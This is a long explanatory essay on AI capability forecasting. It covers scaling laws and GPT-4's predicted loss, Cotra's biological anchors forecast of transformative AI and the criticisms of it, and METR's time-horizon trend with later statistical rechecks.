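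The refitted formula agrees with the other two methods and with a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. It roughly halves the penalty for Gopher's lack of data, from 0.25 to 0.13, but the data penalty is still more than twice the penalty for its size. The practical advice therefore still holds, although anyone who trusted the published interval would have been far too confident in the exact exponent.

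### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the strongest successful test of a scaling law. OpenAI fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results from it, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data, and the prediction was very close.

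OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's programming ability on HumanEval, a benchmark of short problems that a system passes if its code runs correctly. The company set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from systems trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Its predictions, recorded before training finished, were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

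This is much better evidence than the classifier score behind the 47 percent estimate, because the outcome didn't exist when OpenAI made the prediction. But OpenAI chose which predictions to publish, and outsiders could not repeat the exercise without its training data and smaller systems. OpenAI also needed small systems that could already solve each problem occasionally to have a trend to extend, so it left out the hardest problems, even though most people want a capability forecast to predict new abilities.

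### From loss to ability

Users care more about whether a language model can write a working program or add two numbers than about its loss, and these abilities can seem to appear suddenly. Researchers have reported many "emergent" abilities, which were absent in small models and present in large ones, with little sign of them at intermediate sizes.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tasks. If an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only when all five are right, a system that gets each token right half the time gets the whole answer right 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). At 80 percent per token it succeeds 33 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, 77 percent of the time. The score rises sharply even though the underlying skill improves gradually.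 In BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, over 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One required an exact match, and the other gave no credit for a near miss on a multiple-choice question. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored some of the arithmetic tasks with partial credit, the jumps mostly disappeared.

This is a good explanation of why a jump in scores need not mean that something strange has happened inside the system. It helps a forecaster less than it may seem to, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. An addition with one wrong digit, for example, is a wrong answer. To predict that score, the forecaster has to measure small success rates in weak systems, as OpenAI did, and know how the errors combine.

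When researchers pooled published results in 2025, performance followed a predictable trend on only 39 percent of tasks. Realistic changes to the training data, the task or the experimental set-up could change the shape of the trend, and sometimes turned it from rising to falling. The GPT-4 report describes a reversal on a task about judging whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier systems had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted the wrong direction.

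### When loss and ability came apart

Scaling laws like the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws describe only pretraining, the stage in which a system learns to predict text. Since late 2024, developers have put much more effort into a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, still calls loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a system will be after pretraining, but warns that it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights a comparison between two OpenAI systems, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on an index of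 capability. A system with a lower loss can even score lower. A table of the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists a loss of about 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and about 0.902 for o3, yet GPT-4.5 scored only 137.

More evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 systems and proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on this measure. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

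Capability indices, which combine scores from many benchmarks, did not start rising faster at the same point. METR proposed a reason in a note of 5 December, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). AI systems also differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens, for example by working through a problem at length before answering. Improvements in this skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in the loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

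The years before 2026 fit the hypothesis quite well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from systems that reason before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures at around the time these reasoning systems appeared. Capabilities therefore accelerated while the loss was almost flat. The loss later began to fall faster, without a matching change in the capability indices.

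None of this refutes the scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, whereas METR's chart relates loss to time. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. If so, the loss may have followed the same curve throughout, with OpenAI stuck at one point on it until 2026. Better training methods would instead have moved the whole curve. A chart of loss by release date can't distinguish between these explanations. Mowshowitz also points out that the test set was small and that a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have shifted the scores.

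*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) gives a rough estimate of how much progress in capability is not captured by pretraining loss. It compares reasoning systems whose parameters anyone can download. Among systems with the same pretraining loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the leading downloadable systems (52 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75). Ivanov is not sure that the result holds for the most advanced private systems. But even if the estimate is only roughly right, a perfect forecast of loss would leave a large part of progress unexplained.

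### "Laws" and money

The word "law" may have made these curves more persuasive than "regression" would have. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "simple equations govern" parts of the training process, but also that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and how the text is split, and "do not have a fundamental meaning". A good theory might show where the curves should stop working, but according to *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026), explanations from first principles are still limited even in simple settings. The paper uses the fact that a few words are very common and most are rare to derive a power law for a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it. The derived curves closely match experiments on two collections of text, but the model is much simpler than GPT-4.

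The term "scaling laws" also covered two claims with very different support. Kaplan and colleagues had shown that loss falls smoothly as compute increases over a huge range. Their advice on dividing compute between model size and training data was much less secure, because it depended on how they counted parameters and set up training. Developers who followed the advice saw each larger system improve, as the first claim predicted, so they couldn't tell from their results that a different division would have worked better. Finding out required training another model with about as much compute as Gopher but a different division, and DeepMind didn't publish that comparison until 2022.

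Investment can also give a forecast more authority. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a signal separate from scaling laws, describing it as informed bets by firms with their own money at stake. They also say that compute-based forecasts increasingly shape investment, and they list the effect of forecasts on their own outcomes as a problem for the field. If forecasts shape investment, that investment is not independent evidence for them.

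Suppose a company spends $10 billion on chips because a scaling curve predicts a better system, and an analyst then cites the purchase as a sign that progress will continue. The analyst has counted the curve twice. The company may also have unpublished results that justify the purchase, in which case the purchase is additional evidence. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has such results, is relying on the same public curve, or is afraid of a rival. The purchase also makes part of the forecast come true, because the chips will supply more compute, but it doesn't show whether the compute will produce the expected abilities.

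*AI in 2025*, a blog review of the year, puts GPT-4.5's training compute at around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over a thousand times GPT-3's. It reports that apparently smaller systems with better post-training outperformed GPT-4.5, and that OpenAI had already withdrawn the model from its API. The review attributes this to the cost of running such large systems rather than to a breakdown in scaling laws. That explanation is plausible, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3. Even so, investors who used the size of the training run to forecast which system would be most capable would have picked the wrong one.

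## The biological anchors forecast of transformative AI

Scaling laws relate compute to how well a system predicts text, but not to what the system could do to the economy. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to fill that gap using biology in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, and when a developer could afford that much. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the original results as a median of about 2050 and a roughly 15 percent chance of TAI by 2036.

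### Six estimates of the compute

Cotra started with the human brain, which she thought performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Three of her six estimates assume a neural network, the kind of system that developers already train, running at ten times that rate to allow for a less efficient design. Its training compute is

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

*F* is the compute used per second of the system's experience, about 10¹⁶ FLOP. *H*, the effective horizon, is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. The last factor is the number of stretches of that length that training requires. It equals a constant *K* times the number of parameters *P* (about 3 × 10¹⁴) raised to a power α of about 0.8.

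A system learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one learning to master new skills over months may wait months for it. Cotra thought this delay, *H*, could plausibly be anything from one second to several years, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. A year has about 30 million seconds, so raising *H* from one second to one year can change the answer by a factor of about 30 million. She made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons.

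The other three estimates rely more directly on biological quantities, or "anchors":

- **Lifetime:** a brain running for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because GPT-3 had already read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text.
- **Genome:** this keeps the brain-sized network but takes its number of parameters from the number of bytes in the human genome.
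- **Evolution:** Cotra assumed that our average ancestor had the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm. About 10²¹ of them, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

She also excluded the amounts of computation that companies could already afford, reasoning that otherwise somebody would have built such a system. She assumed that better algorithms would reduce each requirement over time, but only up to a limit.

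| Estimate | Median FLOP needed in 2020 | Weight | Requirement halves every | Most it can fall by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

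The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even evolution's compute would not be enough, in which case the model assumes no TAI this century.

The weights largely determine the median, and Cotra acknowledged that they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. The three lowest compute estimates have 35 percent of the weight and the medium-horizon estimate has 30, so if the ranges did not overlap, the halfway point would fall in the middle of the medium-horizon estimate. Making the evolution estimate a billion times higher would not change that halfway point.

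### When a developer could afford it

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists Cotra's assumptions about spending and hardware prices. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every 2.5 years until it reached 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. Cotra originally expected a dollar to buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so the largest run would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

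In the medium-horizon estimate, the compute requirement halves every two years until it reaches its floor of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2040. Affordable compute quadruples every 2.5 years, because spending doubles while the price of compute halves. After eight such periods, it has grown by a factor of 4⁸ ≈ 65,000 to 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, close to the requirement, so a developer can afford the training run in about 2045.

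The full model does this for the whole distribution of requirements. It put the probability that the compute would be affordable at about 8 percent by 2030, 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra used these as rough probabilities of TAI itself for dates 10 to 50 years ahead. Other obstacles could delay TAI and other routes could bring it forward, and she didn't know which effect would be larger.

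How much would it matter if the requirement were wrong by a factor of 1,000? Forecasters often combine hardware and algorithms into "effective compute", which treats halving the requirement as equivalent to doubling the FLOP. While all three of Cotra's trends continue, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2) ≈ 2.5 a year. The date therefore moves by

ln(1,000) / ln(2.5) ≈ 7.5 years

Once algorithms have reached their ceiling, growth slows to about 1.7-fold a year, and the same error shifts the forecast by 12.5 years. At 12-fold growth a year, it would shift the forecast by less than three years. An enormous error in the biological estimate can therefore matter less than a moderate error in the growth rate.

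### How a draft became a reference point

Cotra never officially published the report. In her 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the draft might well contain errors and asked people not to share its key graphics on social media, because the conclusions did not reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The draft runs to over 200 pages with appendices, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*.

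Holden Karnofsky, then one of the foundation's leaders, brought the forecast to a wider audience. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary on his blog Cold Takes, he called it the forecast he found most informative, though he counted its many assumptions against it. He later defended it in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the criticisms he had heard. He wanted readers to take a range from the report rather than a year, but most people who repeated the forecast gave the year.

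The foundation's view mattered because of its money. Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, put the foundation's funds at $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that the 30-year median had in effect controlled the foundation's grants, and he invited insiders to correct him.

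Several people who had worked at or with the foundation replied. One agreed that a median of about 30 years fairly summarised its beliefs around 2020, but said it made little difference to grants for technical research, because funders prefer to act on the earlier scenarios, which are easier to influence. Another, who had overseen its work on AI risk, wrote that a 10 to 50 percent chance by 2036 had been reason enough for urgency. In 2016, four years before the report, the foundation had already cited a chance above 10 percent by 2036 as a reason to prioritise AI. The replies are recollections by interested parties, but they suggest that many people deferred to Cotra's median but that few grants depended on it.

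The report also shaped how other people's forecasts were presented. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, who had strong records on short-range questions. The organisers asked about chip prices, spending and algorithms, then put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model while keeping her compute requirements. This gave a 20 percent chance of affordable compute by 2050 and a median TAI date of about 2090.

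In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), Hadshar warns that the superforecasters probably wouldn't have accepted the model. With their inputs, it gave a probability of about 35 percent for TAI by 2070. When asked directly, they gave a median of 3.75 percent, with TAI defined in the survey by very fast economic growth. Hadshar also reports that some teams cited Cotra's report as an argument for earlier dates. The tournament's forecasts were therefore not fully independent of the report.

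### Objections and replies

Yudkowsky had attacked the method in 2021. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is little help in estimating how much an AI system needs. He later summed up his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false", and added that if he had to name a direction for the error, her timelines were too long. He also expected researchers to find new methods well before 2050.

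The best reply to the first point is that comparisons with nature have had some success elsewhere. Cotra cites a brief investigation that found human technologies tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts, and use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. If such ratios hold across many fields, the brain is a clue to what a machine would need. But one defender in the 2025 discussion called the evidence for this approach "very small and fragile" and said the method was merely better than the alternatives. That seems enough for a first guess, but it's weak support for a median that others would plan around.

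In a 2022 review, Jennifer Lin questioned whether the report could even bound the date. She doubted that the architectures of the time would scale to AGI. She also argued that a developer with as much compute as evolution used would still need a set of candidate algorithms that contains a suitable one and that a computer can search efficiently. Nobody knows how to specify such a set. Cotra had put the probability of failure with that much compute at only 10 percent, and could not see how anyone would defend 50 percent or more. By her figures, DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar had used less compute than our ancestors' nervous systems did in one second, so evolution looked very wasteful. This makes her low probability understandable, though success at a video game doesn't show that the same methods would reach TAI.

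Other critics objected to the averaging. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* reports that David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, mainly criticised its "ecumenical" approach. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) argues that averaging removes random noise but doesn't help if the process generating the estimates is faulty, and that a figure made up mostly of nematodes should have been a warning. Alexander answered that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The weights support him on the median, but the forecast then depends on the medium-horizon estimate, which nobody had tested either.

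A commenter under the same post argued that any bureaucracy can commission a 169-page report with graphs and equations, and that its length is no evidence that it is right. The model's flexibility gives this criticism some weight. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, changed the parameters in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he believed and got a median of around 2030. The same model had now produced dates of 2030, 2050 and 2090. Yudkowsky suspected that the intuition came first and the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo recalled that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but a model can be useful in that way without establishing a date.

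In August 2022, Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040. Among other changes, she raised her estimate of how many FLOP a dollar would buy in 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, because chips had improved, large firms paid less for them and developers were using them more efficiently. A tenfold gain equals only 2.5 years of growth at 2.5-fold a year, so most of the ten-year revision must have come from other judgments.

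### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander returned to the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He found that Cotra was roughly right about spending and hardware prices but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, putting it at about 30 percent a year when the actual figure was about 200 percent. Smaller errors, such as ignoring that training runs were getting longer, also led her to underestimate progress.

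Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on this component. Her main source found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image classifier, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She expected slower progress on a broad task like TAI, so she lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, with halving times of 6 to 8 months. The halving time from image classification was already too long by a factor of about two, and her adjustment at least doubled the error.

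Alexander thinks that correcting this one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. That is true only if the ceiling on algorithmic progress is also removed. In the medium-horizon example, threefold progress a year reaches the thousandfold ceiling by 2026, and the forecast date stays at about 2045. Without the ceiling, the date moves to about 2033.

*Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 analysis by John Crox, puts the growth of effective compute at about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in a successor to Cotra's model. Alexander puts the two rates at 10.7-fold and 3.6-fold. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 multiply out to about 2.5, which fits Crox's baseline better than Alexander's. Crox estimates that physical compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, compared with Cotra's 1.7-fold after 2025, although he doubts that developers can afford that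 pace much beyond 2030. Cotra's spending figure for 2025 held up reasonably well against an Epoch AI estimate, cited in a comment on Crox's analysis, that training GPT-4.5 cost $400 million.

The model's range of dates was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive by the date that is now a typical median forecast. Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who had pointed out one reason: the model used single values rather than distributions for quantities such as the halving times. Cotra had spread the compute requirement over many orders of magnitude but kept the growth rates fixed.

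None of these corrections tests the compute requirement itself. Alexander notes that the updated numbers give AGI in 2030, "which matches the current vibes", but that is agreement with other forecasts rather than with an outcome. GPT-4.5 provides some evidence against the lowest anchor, since its training used about 400 times the compute Cotra estimated for a human lifetime and it plainly was not transformative. The estimates given most of the weight in the forecast remain untested, and the original median of 2050 could still be right.

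Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) added a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. Crox's update moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to about 2030. But it assumes that 2024 systems could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and it keeps Davidson's judgment that going from 1 to 100 percent takes about a million times more effective compute. Epoch AI's GATE (2025), which links compute to a model of the whole economy, also has to assume how automation rises with effective compute, over a range no economy has reached.

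## METR's time-horizon trend

Unlike the biological anchors forecast, which depended on a compute requirement that nobody could measure, METR's trend is based on how long tasks take people, which can be timed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025), Kwa, West and colleagues found that the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend continues for a few more years, it will reach tasks that take a person a month.

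The doubling has continued since then and has probably sped up. It is much less clear how well the trend describes ordinary work, which is what most people want to learn from the chart.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR started with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds. A task that takes about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program to do it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

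METR hired professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience and timed them on most of these tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the time themselves.

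Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, with software that let it run commands and see the results. METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a curve to each system's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Frey and Osborne used the same S-shaped function for their automation probabilities. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 0.5, so *h* is the task length at which the system should succeed half the time. METR calls this the 50 percent time horizon.

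Suppose a system has a 50 percent horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6. The curve gives it a 65 percent chance of completing a half-hour task, 35 percent for a two-hour task and 14 percent for an eight-hour task. Its chance reaches 80 percent only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less, a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. That ratio is realistic, because the 80 percent horizons in METR's data were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones.

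Finally, METR plotted the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which on this scale means a constant doubling time. In a revised version of the paper, the horizons run from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The doubling time is 207 days, with a 95 percent interval from 166 to 240.

Kwa and colleagues trusted this slope more than the horizon of any one system. If every task really took people twice as long as METR thought, every horizon would double and the slope would stay the same. Even a tenfold error in all the horizons would shift the forecast date by just under two years (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings at seven months each). The slope would change only if the proportional error varied with task length.

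### Extrapolating to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues extended the line to one month, or 167 working hours, partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Getting from there to 167 hours takes

log₂(167 / 5) ≈ 5.06 doublings

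Five doublings at seven months each would take about 35 months, until late 2028. At four months each, they would take about 20 months, until mid-2027.

The paper's own central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval about two years wide. The interval allows for chance in the selection of tasks and systems, noise in the human times, and different statistical settings. It does not allow for a change in the trend or for differences between the test tasks and real work. Kwa and colleagues wrote that those two account for most of their uncertainty, so quoting the interval alone understates it.

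The past data don't determine the shape of the curve either. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models to METR's results and found that they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR defends the exponential curve on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on the grounds that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. An exponential is a sensible default, but a good fit to past data is the easiest test to pass. Some timelines models built on the trend assume that growth will be faster than exponential.

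### How the chart spread

Within days, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was using the trend in his writing on when AGI might arrive. Official and policy reports, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, later cited it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that an article in the New York Times called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and that another compared the trend to Moore's law, the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Jacob Steinhardt compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and suggested that it could do for AI risk what that curve had done for climate policy. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart also helped to inspire calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and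 US Senator Bernie Sanders.

These examples show great influence on public argument, but they are weaker evidence of reliance in the strict sense because none of them is a budget or a rule.

The chart is appealing partly because people who couldn't interpret a pretraining loss can understand a unit like "two hours of a programmer's work." The journalist Derek Thompson has remarked that a metric gains popularity as it loses precision. The time horizon fits this pattern quite well, since its error bars were widening while its audience grew.

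People who repeated the trend also simplified it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but it actually showed one every seven months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the line to a working year of 2,000 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and 2,000 hours is seven doublings beyond that. The paper warns that its dates are extrapolations and that its uncertainty bands don't account for the choice of tasks, but a reader who sees only a date with a narrow band around it could easily miss this.

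### What half the time means

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, objected early on that how long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, so a single figure for the length of task AI can do means little. Obvious examples support him. As *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out, AI systems fail at some simple spatial reasoning problems and quickly finish other tasks that would take people extremely long.

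For METR's tasks, however, the objection is not very strong. The logarithm of the time humans took accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in average success rates, so longer tasks were harder for AI systems. The objection is much stronger when someone applies the horizon to other kinds of work.

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, the time-horizon paper's lead author, published a list of limitations on METR's website because he thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all their horizons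 together, but he still saw little point in caring whether a new system was 10 or 20 percent ahead of the last one.

The horizon also varies with the type of task. When METR applied the same method to other kinds of tasks, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a system operates a computer by looking at the screen. A system with a five-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of only 3 to 7.5 minutes for those tasks. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, whose prices should roughly reflect the hours of work. OpenAI found that a system's success rate on the benchmark did not correlate with the price of the job, and Kwa said he still didn't know why.

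The horizon measures how long a task would take a person. Many readers also mistake it for how long an AI system can work without supervision, but AI systems are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A manager also can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to notice. With a β of 0.6, a system with a five-hour horizon reaches 98 percent only on tasks of up to about three minutes. This figure is uncertain because METR has too few tasks to measure very high success rates. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

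The 50 percent is an average across tasks, and success rates on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users who know which tasks fall into the first group can get much more out of such a system than the 50 percent suggests, but those who don't know have to check everything.

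### The trend against later systems

METR published its slope in March 2025, so later systems provide an out-of-sample test. According to Kwa, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, which corresponds to a doubling every three and a half months. A doubling every seven months would have produced 2^(9/7) ≈ 2.4-fold growth.

Other people noticed the change as it happened. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was around 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. He had earlier seen fairly good arguments that systems might reach an eight-hour horizon by then, but they had not.

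Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, had the same problem. In January 2026 she forecast the longest horizon any system would have at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to a median of 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

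The trend therefore correctly predicted that fast exponential growth would continue, but badly underestimated its rate. It is one of the few commonly used AI forecasts that anyone could check within a year and find too slow.

The new measurements are much noisier than the old ones, though. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of about 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. METR was running out of tasks that the best systems couldn't do, so it had few failures from which to estimate their limits. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that were longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but it solved only four reliably.

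METR had already tried to fix this with Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks that it released in January 2026. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, according to METR (2026). But of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that the new set isn't an independent check on the old one, because the two share 155 tasks.

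Small decisions in the analysis also started to matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curves had lowered the estimated horizons of recent systems by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on older ones. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos to the chart, with the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

### Rechecking the human times and the curve

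Two outside analyses in late 2026 tested whether the trend could be a product of METR's method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined the estimates of how long tasks take people, which METR treats as exact even when few or no people completed the task. Accounting for this uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14 percent. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task is long raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

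The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. This strongly supports the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias without more data from METR. If METR had given harder tasks to better programmers, the times for long tasks would be too short, which would make the horizons of the newest systems too low compared with those of older systems. The true doubling time would then be even shorter than METR's estimate. Kwa raised a related worry, which he credited to his colleague Tom Cunningham. METR mostly guessed the lengths of its longest tasks, so a systematic error in those guesses could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

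Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, instead questioned METR's formula for the curve, which assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They let data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems determine this relationship, and found that tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes were all roughly equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

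Nguyen and Fithian compared the two approaches by fitting each one to about four-fifths of the groups of related tasks and predicting how AI systems would do on the rest. Their curves had better average scores than the METR-style baseline on all 12 measures, including versions of the Brier score. The improvement was concentrated among systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from around the time of GPT-4. The two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest systems. The correction therefore changes the earlier part of the trend more than its recent slope, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the exponential growth.

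Nguyen and Fithian also estimated a general ability score for each system, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and visibly better than their own corrected horizons did. So METR may have been measuring a real and very regular improvement but assigning the wrong number of minutes to some of it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* takes the clear trend line as a sign that METR is "measuring something real". That seems right, but a smooth trend doesn't show what METR is measuring.

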